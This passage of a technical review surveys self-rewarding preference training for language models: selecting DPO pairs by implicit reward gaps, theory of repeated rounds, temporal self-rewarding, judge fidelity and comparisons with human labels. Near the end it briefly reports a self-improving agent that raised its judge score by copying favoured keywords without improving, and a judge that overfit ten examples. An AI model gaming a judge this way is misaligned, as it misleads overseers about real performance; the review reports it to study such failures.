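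The filter also relies on the policy not having memorised wrong labels in the first round, because a policy that had memorised them would give the mislabelled pairs large gaps. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared implicit rewards with separate preference models and found that implicit rewards could memorise randomly flipped labels completely.

The gaps seem to depend more on the pairs than on the particular policy. Ko and colleagues measured the overlap between the subsets that different models selected, dividing the number of pairs in both subsets by the number in at least one. The overlap was never below 0.83, while two random 70% subsets would average about 0.54.

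Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, make a theoretical case for large gaps. They consider pairs in which both the true preference and the policy's implicit reward separate the two answers by at least a set amount. Let γ be the share of such pairs. Their upper bound on how large the gradient remains after a given number of steps contains the factor

$$1 + \mu\gamma c_0, \qquad -1 < c_0 < 0$$

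where μ is how often training samples these pairs compared with uniform sampling. If γ is 0.4 and c₀ is −0.8, the factor is 0.68 under uniform sampling and 0.36 when training samples the large-gap pairs twice as often. A smaller factor gives a stronger guarantee that training will settle quickly. (The published theorem restricts μ to values below 1, which would sample these pairs less often and weaken the guarantee, so the argument needs μ to be above 1.)

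This result concerns training speed, not the quality of the final policy. The gradient is small when the policy already ranks a pair correctly and confidently, so training may settle quickly because there is little left to learn. The analysis assumes labels drawn from the true preference probabilities, so it does not cover the systematic errors a policy makes when it labels its own answers.

### Keeping the small gaps

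Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, studied which pairs are worth paying someone to label. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and had it write eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. They used the trained model's implicit reward to select pairs of these answers. PairRM, the separate ranking model that Kim and colleagues used as a baseline for SPA, labelled the selected pairs in place of a human annotator.

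They applied the selection in two ways, choosing one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt or choosing among prompts that each had one random pair. In both cases, pairs with the smallest gaps gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2, followed by randomly selected pairs and then pairs with the largest gaps. After they had trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps, adding the remaining 5,000 made the policy worse. Selecting the smallest gaps also kept improving the policy over several rounds, while random selection brought little or no further gain.

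The labels are essential to this result. The next table shows how often the policy's implicit reward agreed with PairRM on the selected pairs.

| Selection | Smallest gaps | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Among pairs for the same prompt | 55.0% | 63.1% |
| Among prompts | 54.1% | 60.7% |

If the policy had labelled the smallest-gap pairs itself, about 45% of its labels would have differed from PairRM's. PairRM labelled the pairs instead, so those 45% became corrections to the policy. PairRM also judged the final models, as did GPT-4. When PairRM is the judge, its labels are correct by definition, which is the most favourable condition for using small-gap pairs. The study therefore doesn't conflict with DICE, in which the policy labels its own large-gap pairs.

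*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* also favours pairs with small gaps, but selects them from four existing datasets. The scores came from a separate Llama 3 8B model that had already been trained with DPO, so they are not self-rewards. The researchers used the datasets' own labels, which came from people in SHP and from automatic systems in the other three. They then trained a different 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

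They compared this with the full dataset and with four other ways of choosing 10%. ZIP keeps text that is hard to compress, DiverseEvol keeps pairs that differ from one another, and SDPO favours pairs with large margins and low uncertainty. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 2.57%.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps | Full dataset | Random | ZIP | DiverseEvol | SDPO |
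|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 17.84% | 16.58% | 17.22% | 16.98% | 16.58% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 18.13% | 19.60% | 18.74% | 17.75% | 17.46% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 18.44% | 17.53% | 17.83% | 17.20% | 16.69% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.74% | 18.57% | 18.34% | 17.52% | 18.09% |

Pairs with small gaps beat every other 10% subset on all four datasets, but their lead over random selection was only 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test instructions, chance could produce a difference of that size on any one dataset, though it is less likely to put the same method ahead on all four. A random tenth of the data also did about as well as the full dataset, so there was little room for any selection method to help.

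The researchers also trained reward models on the selected pairs, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With the Skywork data, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9% for pairs with small gaps, 71.9% for a random tenth, 73.0% for the longest tenth and 78.1% for the full dataset. Length therefore explains only a small part of the small-gap pairs' advantage over random selection. The model trained on small-gap pairs did badly on the reasoning questions, scoring 61.4% against 83.5% for the full dataset. On SHP, accuracy peaked when the researchers kept 15% of the pairs and fell sharply when they kept only 5%.

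Calling these pairs difficult may be misleading. The ranking uses the signed gap, so it starts with the pairs on which the selector most strongly disagrees with the label. If the selector disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, the chosen tenth contains only disagreements and no close calls. This is quite likely, because the policy in the study by Yang and colleagues disagreed with PairRM on more than a third of even its largest-gap pairs. The method may work because most of the labels it relies on are right, and it would probably do badly on data with many swapped labels.

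The theoretical argument for the method does not fully explain its results either. It relies on DPO pushing harder on pairs with small margins, but those margins come from the selector, and the model being trained starts with the same push on every pair.

### The quality of the chosen answer

A gap can be large because the chosen answer is excellent or because the rejected one is terrible. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated these two causes. Their main theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

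$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO favours answers that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Let π_w and π_l be the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel and the trained policy is exactly π_w, so it does no better than the chosen answers. The rejected answers often matter less than the chosen ones, because replacing one kind of terrible answer with another mainly changes the ratio π_w/π_l where π_w is already close to zero.

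Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A separate 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork ranked five answers to each prompt, and its scores determined both the selection and the labels. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
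|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the worst answer with a high-quality one as the rejected answer reduced performance by 2.9 points, while replacing the best answer with a low-quality one as the chosen answer reduced it by 10.7 points. Both changes shrink the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the gap alone cannot explain why the second reduced performance more.

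Another experiment more directly separated the effect of the gap from that of the chosen answers' quality. With the chosen answers unchanged, increasing the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%, and increasing it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. With the gap nearly constant, better chosen answers raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% for large gaps and from 21.3% to 28.4% for small ones.

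Pan and colleagues also show that if the chosen answers are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones, DPO with a small β is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In their experiments, this kind of DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning, and 19.0% on Open Assistant 2, compared with 18.7%.

These results show that implicit rewards are limited as a filter because they are not comparable across prompts. They can be used to rank answers to one prompt, but not to find the prompts with the best chosen answers. Written grades can be compared across prompts if the judge is accurate enough. When the policy writes both answers, the chosen one can be no better than the best answer it sampled. Sampling more answers per prompt may therefore help more than filtering the pairs afterwards, as long as the best answer gets the highest score.

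### Selection against random sampling

Random sampling takes almost no computation, so a selection method has to beat it by enough to justify the extra computation. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, using four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They tested online DPO, where the current policy generates new answers throughout training.

Their active method picks the prompts on which the policy's answers have the lowest average log-probability, a sign of uncertainty, and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. It therefore combines uncertain prompts with confident pairs and does not test small gaps. Because a separate reward model or a GPT-5 judge supplied every label, the experiment tests only whether the policy's own scores can select useful pairs, not self-rewarding as a whole.

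Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a strong Skywork reward model as the labeller, both methods won 50% to 60% of comparisons with the starting model, with no significant difference between them. With GPT-5-mini as the labeller, active selection did worse than random. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection.

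Active selection did prevent some failures. Oh and colleagues measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks after training Gemma-2B to be harmless. With random selection, accuracy fell by 9.6 points under one reward model and 12.4 under another. These averages varied widely between runs because some collapsed. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models and did not produce meaningful gains in win rate.

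The next table compares the studies by who selected the pairs and who labelled them.

| Study | Score used for selection | Source of the labels | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, existing pairs | The policy's implicit reward | GPT-4 or people | Largest 70% of gaps |
| Ko and colleagues, new pairs | The policy's implicit reward | The policy's implicit reward | Adding the largest gaps |
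| Su and colleagues, theory | True preferences and the policy's implicit reward | True preferences | Large gaps, for speed |
| Yang and colleagues | The policy's implicit reward | PairRM | Smallest gaps |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* | A separate Llama 3 model | People or automatic systems | Smallest 10% of gaps |
| Pan and colleagues | A separate reward model | The same reward model | Best chosen answers |
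| Oh and colleagues | The policy's log-probability and implicit reward | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent winner |

The results are broadly consistent with label noise determining whether confident or difficult pairs work better. Pairs with small gaps did best when PairRM's judgements were treated as correct, and SeRA's lead grew when Ko and colleagues corrupted the labels. But no experiment compared small and large gaps while varying label quality, and the studies also used different models and kept different amounts of data. These differences matter on UltraFeedback, where SeRA, which discards the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, improved on iterative DPO, while the difficulty-based method matched training on the full dataset using only the 10% with the smallest gaps.

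None of these studies had a policy label its own answers and then compared training on pairs with large gaps to training on pairs with small ones. The arithmetic favours large gaps in that case. The closest test is ScPO's vote filter, where a stricter threshold helped until it left too few pairs to train on. SPA avoids this loss of data by softening the labels of its least confident pairs instead of discarding them.

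## When repeated self-rewarding improves a model and when it fails

Each new policy can write and score its own answers, so researchers can repeat self-rewarding for any number of rounds. Some policies have improved for four rounds, while others peaked early or fell below their starting point. Repetition helps only if the scores still rank the better answer higher after the policy has changed, and the answers in each pair still differ enough for the policy to learn from them through DPO.

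### A theory of repeated self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a simple version of the loop. In each round, the policy π_t writes two answers, y and y′, to each of n prompts, and the self-reward is the log-probability log π_t(y | x). Training then fits the margin m, measured against π_t, to the reward gap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum \Big(m - \big[\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y' \mid x)\big]\Big)^2$$

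If training fits every pair perfectly, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 60% to the drying explanation for stale bread and 40% to the starch explanation. With β = 1, each round squares the ratio of their probabilities, so the drying explanation rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. With β = 0.1, it reaches 99% in one round. In both cases, the most likely answer stays the same and its probability increases.

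In practice, training sees only a limited number of answers, and the policy's most likely answer may not be among them. The paper measures this difficulty with the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here y*_t(x) is the policy's most likely answer to prompt x. An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so κ_t is roughly the number of answers that must be sampled from the policy to get y*_t(x). If y*_t(x) is 100 tokens long and each token has probability 0.9, κ_t is about 38,000.

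The first theorem concerns a single round. It shows that in the worst case, whatever the algorithm, the share of prompts on which the new policy gives its favourite answer a probability of 50% or less is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of different policies that training could produce. The 50% threshold matters for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Greedy decoding always finds an answer with a probability above 50%, but it can miss a less likely favourite. Suppose 60% of answers start with "The", split evenly among three continuations, and 40% are a single answer starting with "Starch". The "Starch" answer is the most likely one, but greedy decoding starts with "The" and ends with an answer that has a probability of 20%.

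The main theorem covers T rounds. Let F be the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability,

$$F \lesssim \frac{B}{\gamma\,\delta\, n^{1/2}}, \qquad B = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The constant c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run assigns to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a policy's most likely and second most likely responses. The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the ideal solution and that β is no larger than about 1/√n.

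Only the second term of B depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that repetition overcomes a poor start, but rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. Because c covers every round, including the starting policy, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first, even after one round. If n is 10,000, c is 0.01 and κ₀ is 100, the largest value allowed, B is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it can never fall below 10.

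### How the theory differs from practice

The guarantee concerns the policy's confidence in the answer it gives the highest probability, which may be wrong. A policy that became certain of the drying explanation would fully satisfy the guarantee. When the paper refers to the quality of the initial model, it means how concentrated the model's probabilities are, not how good its answers are.

Most published methods also use a different reward from the one in the theorem. SPA and DICE compare the policy with an earlier model, which worked better in SPA than log-probability alone. Written grades are further from the theory, because a judge can give a higher grade to the less likely of two answers. Training on such grades can change the policy's most likely answer, for better or worse, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

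Log-probability also tends to favour short answers, since every extra token lowers the total, whereas judge scores and implicit rewards tend to favour long ones. The theory assumes that all answers have the same length, which avoids this problem. Its squared loss gives each pair a target margin, while most self-rewarding methods use hard labels, which set no target. The paper extends its guarantee to linear softmax models, a simple class, but leaves the extension to full transformers, the networks behind current language models, as an open problem.

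According to the paper, the theory explains why models in self-rewarding experiments often improve quickly and then level off. But the plateau has other possible causes, such as the policy's best and worst answers becoming too similar.

### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

In ordinary self-rewarding, the chosen and rejected answers come from the same policy, so both get better as the policy improves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. The gap in grades between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

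They argue that this eventually stops DPO from learning. The gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

If the two answers were identical, the terms in the brackets would cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that, for similar answers, the size of the difference is at most C‖h_w − h_l‖, where h_w and h_l are the internal representations of the two answers.

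The theorem does not guarantee a small gradient when the representations are similar, because C can vary from pair to pair and the theorem doesn't limit how large it can be. For example, "starch recrystallises faster in the cold" and "starch recrystallises slower in the cold" differ by one word, but DPO can still learn from that word. The AdamW optimiser also partly compensates when all gradients shrink together. A more likely problem is that the judge mislabels more pairs when the answers are close in quality.

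The policy kept improving in this experiment despite the loss of contrast, though that loss may have slowed training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after each of the four rounds.

### Pairs from past and future models

Temporal Self-Rewarding restores the contrast by taking answers from different versions of the model. Each round has two phases:

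1. The current policy and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current policy grades all of them. The current policy's best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the original model's worst, unless the current policy's own worst has an equal or lower grade. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
2. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current policy grades them. If the best of these has a higher grade than the chosen answer from the first phase, it takes that answer's place. The rejected answer stays the same. DPO on the revised pairs, again starting from the current policy, produces the next policy.

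Each round of Wang and colleagues' method includes two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. All the models first learned to grade from 1,871 examples on which GPT-4o's ranking matched the ratings in UltraFeedback. The table shows results after the final round, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, start | Self-rewarding | Temporal | Arena-Hard, start | Self-rewarding | Temporal |
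|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 13.0% | 38.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% | 6.3% | 12.8% | 15.7% |

The gains were large for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but small for the 70-billion-parameter one. For the smallest model, the raw win rate rose from 3.4% with ordinary self-rewarding to 8.2%. But the length-controlled rate hardly changed, which suggests the model mainly learned to write longer answers.

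Most of the benefit came from the past model. Without the future model, Llama 3.1 8B reached 25.7% after four rounds, against 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding and 27.9% for the full method. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that the rejected answer's quality mattered less than the chosen one's. But they trained for only one round, in which the worst of five answers may still have been clearly bad.

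The temporal method doesn't depend on the policy grading its own answers. When an outside judge, the 13-billion-parameter Auto-J, did all the grading for Llama 3.1 8B, the final Arena-Hard score was 13.8% with ordinary self-rewarding and 22.4% with the temporal method, both higher than with self-grading. However, the temporal method's length-controlled win rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9% between the first and second rounds, while its raw win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%. Length seems a likely cause here too. If newer models write longer answers, pairing new chosen answers with old rejected ones trains the policy to write more, regardless of quality.

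Training on conversational prompts also slightly improved results on other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with ordinary self-rewarding and to 56.3% with the temporal method. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it rose from 50.5% to 51.8% and 54.4% respectively.

Wang and colleagues say that the method stops working if ordinary self-rewarding brings no improvement. The method relies on the current policy being better than the original one. If training has made the policy worse, a larger contrast between old and new answers only makes the mistake easier to learn, unless the judge detects the decline. The method therefore still depends on how accurately the policy grades answers.

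### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied this accuracy directly. They define self-reward fidelity as the agreement between the policy's scores and a trusted evaluator's scores on the policy's own current answers:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

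Here r is the self-reward and o is the evaluator's score, both between 0 and 1. When both are yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which they agree.

Most of the experiments used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt and judged each one safe or unsafe. DPO then trained it on pairs built from those verdicts. Answer quality was the share of answers that GPT-5, the trusted evaluator, approved. This measure covers only safety. Under the published judging instructions, a policy that refused every request would pass, so a higher score doesn't mean the answers became more useful.

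Over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B's fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1% and its answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different levels of initial fidelity, which they lowered by flipping a random share of the policy's correct verdicts or raised by correcting some of the wrong ones. With corrected verdicts, answer quality reached as high as 95.6%.

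Flipping verdicts soon eliminated the improvement. At an initial fidelity of 80.6%, quality rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds. It fell by 6.1 points at 76.3% fidelity and by 13.3 points at 72.1%. At 17.0% fidelity, where most verdicts were the opposite of GPT-5's, quality ended at 11.6%.

### Separating bad labels from feedback

Wrong labels would harm DPO even if they came from an outside source. In self-rewarding, they can also damage the judge, because the same parameters write and judge the answers. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues flipped verdicts only in the first round, then continued training in two ways. In one, the latest policy judged its own answers as usual. In the other, a frozen copy of the original model judged the policy's new answers while the policy kept training.

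The next table shows the changes in answer quality, in percentage points.

| Initial fidelity | First round, shared | Rounds 2 and 3, co-evolving judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.1 lower at most |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.1 lower at most |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the flipped labels lowered quality by only half a point in the first round. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by a further 12.8 points with the co-evolving judge but by only 0.1 with the frozen one. At 76.3%, the policy improved in the first round before declining, so a developer who checked only answer quality after that round would have seen no reason to stop.

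The frozen judge in this experiment was the original model, which was fairly good, with a fidelity of 84.8%, and nobody flipped its verdicts after the first round. The comparison therefore shows that one round of bad labels can damage a co-evolving judge, and that restoring the original judge largely prevents further decline. It did not test a frozen judge that was unreliable from the start.

The results also don't form a smooth curve. With the co-evolving judge, the further loss was 9.2 points at an initial fidelity of 67.8%, smaller than at 72.1%. The study doesn't establish the statistical significance of its point estimates, so the exact levels are less certain than the large difference between the two judges.

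Freezing the judge slightly lowers performance when training is going well. Without flipped labels, Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with a co-evolving one. *J-Zero* (2026) gives stronger evidence for updating the judge. It trains three models together: one sets the tasks, one answers them and one judges the answers. The paper reports that performance kept improving for ten rounds, while earlier methods levelled off within two, and attributes this to the judge's continued training. But J-Zero's judge is a separate reward model with its own training objective, so training the answering model doesn't change the judge's parameters. The two studies are compatible if updating a judge helps when it is trained to judge better, but is risky when it changes only as a side effect of other training.

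### A small model that declined without interference

Llama 3.2 3B declined without any flipped verdicts. Its initial answer quality was 88.6%, nearly the same as the 8-billion-parameter model's, but its fidelity was much lower, at 71.8%. After three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, its quality had fallen to 45.4% and its fidelity to 44.4%. CREAM, which softens the labels when successive policies rank answers differently, slowed the decline, but the model still ended at 56.4%.

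Size alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained stably on the same task. The two Llama models also differ in more than fidelity, so comparing them doesn't prove that low fidelity caused the decline. The experiment with flipped verdicts is better evidence because it changed the labels but kept the same model. When Zhu and colleagues corrected enough of the 3-billion-parameter model's verdicts to raise its initial fidelity to about 80%, its quality improved for one or two rounds before levelling off.

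### Protecting the judge during training

The two roles affect each other through the gradient. Let L_judge be a loss that measures the model's errors as a judge, g the gradient of the loss used to train its answers, and η the learning rate. After one small step of gradient descent, the judging loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{judge}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{judge}}(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{judge}}$$

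If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, learning to answer better also improves the judge. If wrong labels make g point against the judging gradient, the same step makes the judge worse, and the judge produces worse labels in the next round. Zhu and colleagues prove this only for a single step and leave open how the errors would build up over several rounds.

Their remedy, Projection Decoupling Defense, removes part of the update that would change the judge's verdicts. It starts with 16 fixed questions and answers, called probes. At the beginning of each round, it computes how the parameters affect the model's relative preference for "safe" or "unsafe" on each probe. These 16 gradients define a set of sensitive directions, which the columns of a matrix Q represent. In its simplest form, the method changes each gradient to

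$$\hat g = g - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} g$$

With α = 0.5, the method halves the part of the update that lies in directions the verdicts are sensitive to. For example, if an update has two components, 3 in a sensitive direction and 4 in a direction that doesn't affect the verdicts, the method changes them to 1.5 and 4. It requires no outside labels, and it added 2.4% to the training time for Llama 3.1 8B.

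On Llama 3.2 3B, the method raised final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4% and fidelity from 44.4% to 67.9%. Both were still lower than before self-rewarding began, so the model would have been safer without it. On the three more stable models, the method lowered final quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points compared with ordinary training. Manipulating the training prompts could also make self-rewarding deteriorate. In those tests, the method raised final quality by 2.9 to 34.5 points for models trained on their own written verdicts.

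The method's main limitation is that it can't distinguish good changes to the judge from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues checked this with GPT-5's labels in the third round of an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B run. Measured by squared size, 45% of what the method removed would have improved the judge, 40% would have made it worse, and the rest was too uncertain to classify. Removing the sensitive part completely, with α = 1, lowered final quality from 91.9% to 90.5%.

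The sensitive directions are also approximate. The method computes them once per round, so they become less accurate as the parameters change. They also depend on the probes, and safety probes helped much less when the model trained on science or general-knowledge questions.

### Why there is no universal threshold

The results don't support a fixed fidelity threshold, such as 80%, above which self-rewarding works. At an initial fidelity of about 72%, Llama 3.1 8B lost 13 points of answer quality and Llama 3.2 3B lost 43. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen 3 4B started at 78.5% fidelity and its answer quality still rose, from 32.2% to 34.6%. On the safety task, Llama 3.2 3B stopped improving at a similar fidelity, between 74.6% and 77.4%.

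One reason is that fidelity depends on how many of the policy's answers are good. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers are safe. A judge that approves everything agrees with the evaluator on 90 of them, so its fidelity is 90%, but every pair is a tie and DPO has nothing to learn from. A second judge rejects all 10 unsafe answers and 15 safe ones. Its fidelity is lower, at 85%, but its pairs are more useful. Every answer it approves is safe and 40% of those it rejects are unsafe, so it never ranks an unsafe answer above a safe one.

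Llama 3.1 8B had an initial fidelity of 85%, but 89.9% of its answers were safe, so it would have scored higher by approving all of them. An initial fidelity of 85% would be much more impressive on a task where half the answers were wrong.

The controlled experiment used random flips, which probably do less damage than systematic errors, such as approving any harmful answer that begins with a polite warning. The threshold for random errors may therefore be too low for a judge that makes systematic ones.

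### Measuring fidelity

Computing fidelity requires the evaluator's score, o, as well as the policy's scores. If the policy supplied both, the result would measure only the policy's consistency.

Estimating fidelity can take fairly few outside labels. In Zhu and colleagues' full evaluation, Llama 3.1 8B had a fidelity of 91.1% after the third round. Their estimates from 32 labelled answers averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and those from 256 averaged 91.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Simple random sampling would give larger standard deviations, about 5 points for 32 labels and 1.8 for 256, so other developers will probably get less precise estimates.

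Such a sample can reveal a collapse but may miss the start of one. In the controlled experiment, a run with an initial fidelity of 80.6% stayed level, while one that started at 76.3% lost six points. With 256 randomly chosen answers, the standard error at that level is about 2.6 points, too large to distinguish the two starting values reliably. New labels are also needed after each round, because fidelity is measured on the policy's current answers.

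Developers also need to keep these labels separate from any examples they use to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving software agents, describes a judge that was tuned on ten examples and learned to match those ten instead of human judgement in general. In another case, the agent raised its score by copying keywords that the judge scored highly, without becoming more precise. Scores from the same judge would have shown only improvement.

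An outside evaluator can be wrong too. In the safety experiments, fidelity means agreement with GPT-5, so any mistake that GPT-5 and the policy share counts as a correct verdict. Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier, and measured fidelity changed by at most 1.4 points, but they tried this on only one model and one dataset.

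## Self-generated signals compared with human labels

A fair comparison between self-rewards and human labels changes only the labels. Both training runs start from the same model and use the same prompts, answers and number of pairs, and one evaluator judges both results. The answers need to be the same because a policy may learn more from pairs it wrote itself, whoever labels them. The choice of evaluator also matters, because a policy trained on GPT-4's labels has an advantage if GPT-4 also judges the results. Neither the published comparison for DLMA nor the one for SPA meets this standard.

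### DLMA against human-labelled pairs

Liu and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter DLMA model, trained on scores from opposing prompts, with two models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's original pairs and human labels. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' answers.

| Trained on human labels with | DLMA wins | DLMA loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| RLHF using PPO | 40% | 38% | 22% |

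With 2,000 test questions, the standard error of the difference between wins and losses is about two points, so DLMA's lead over DPO is too large to be sampling noise, but its lead over RLHF could be.

In each comparison, the methods shared a starting model and an evaluator but trained on different answers. The human labels applied to existing answers from other sources, whereas DLMA's policy wrote its own pairs under prompts designed to make the two answers differ. DLMA's loss also included an offset. DLMA's 11-point lead over DPO therefore combines the effects of the answers, the offset and the labels, and much of it could come from training on the policy's own answers.

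The PPO results support this explanation. Under PPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training, regardless of which pairs were used to train the reward model. DLMA beat PPO with self-generated pairs by 42% to 15%, but beat PPO with human labels by only 40% to 38%. The human-labelled data therefore seems to have produced the better reward model, although Liu and colleagues did not compare the two PPO policies directly.

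The lead over human-labelled DPO may not be reliable either. In the later TIS-DPO experiments, plain DPO did much better on PKU-SafeRLHF's human-labelled pairs than on self-generated ones. The self-generated pairs gave better results only with an elaborate weighting scheme.

A better test would have people label the policy's own pairs, then run DPO once with the human labels and once with the automatic ones. Liu and colleagues collected human labels for 1,000 self-generated pairs, but used them to check GPT-4's judgements and the automatic labels, not to train a policy.

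### SPA and the origin of UltraFeedback's labels

Kim and colleagues report that SPA, which uses a few labels to start a much larger round of self-labelling, beat training on all of UltraFeedback while using only 3.3% of that dataset's labels. They describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored each answer separately for overall quality and rated all four answers to a prompt together on finer criteria. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) also lists UltraFeedback as ranked by language models and PKU-SafeRLHF as ranked by people.

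GPT-4's labels carry information about human preferences. A Llama 2 13B reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, agreed with people on 65% to 68% of pairs in four human preference benchmarks. But that level of agreement is not enough to treat a GPT-4-labelled dataset as a human-labelled baseline.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the model trained on all the labels, Zephyr-7B-β, was an existing public model that Kim and colleagues did not train under their own settings. It had the same base model and instruction-tuning data as SPA and a similar number of preference pairs, since SPA added about 58,000 self-labelled pairs to its 2,000 seed pairs. But most of SPA's answers came from its own policy, while UltraFeedback's came from other models. The judge on AlpacaEval 2 was GPT-4 Turbo, which is closely related to the model that supplied UltraFeedback's labels.

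SPA's result therefore shows that a policy can learn some of GPT-4's preferences from 2,000 labels and extend them to its own answers. A judge related to GPT-4 rated this method above using 30 times as many labels on other models' answers. This is useful to anyone with few labels, but it doesn't show whether self-rewards can replace human labels.

### The same answers labelled by people and by a model

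Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a much fairer comparison. They took existing pairs with human labels and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used reinforcement learning to train policies from the same small model, PaLM 2 XS. People judged the policies' answers without knowing which set of labels had been used. They ranked the answers without ties on summarisation and helpfulness, and rated each answer separately on harmlessness.

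| Measure | Starting model | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate against the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
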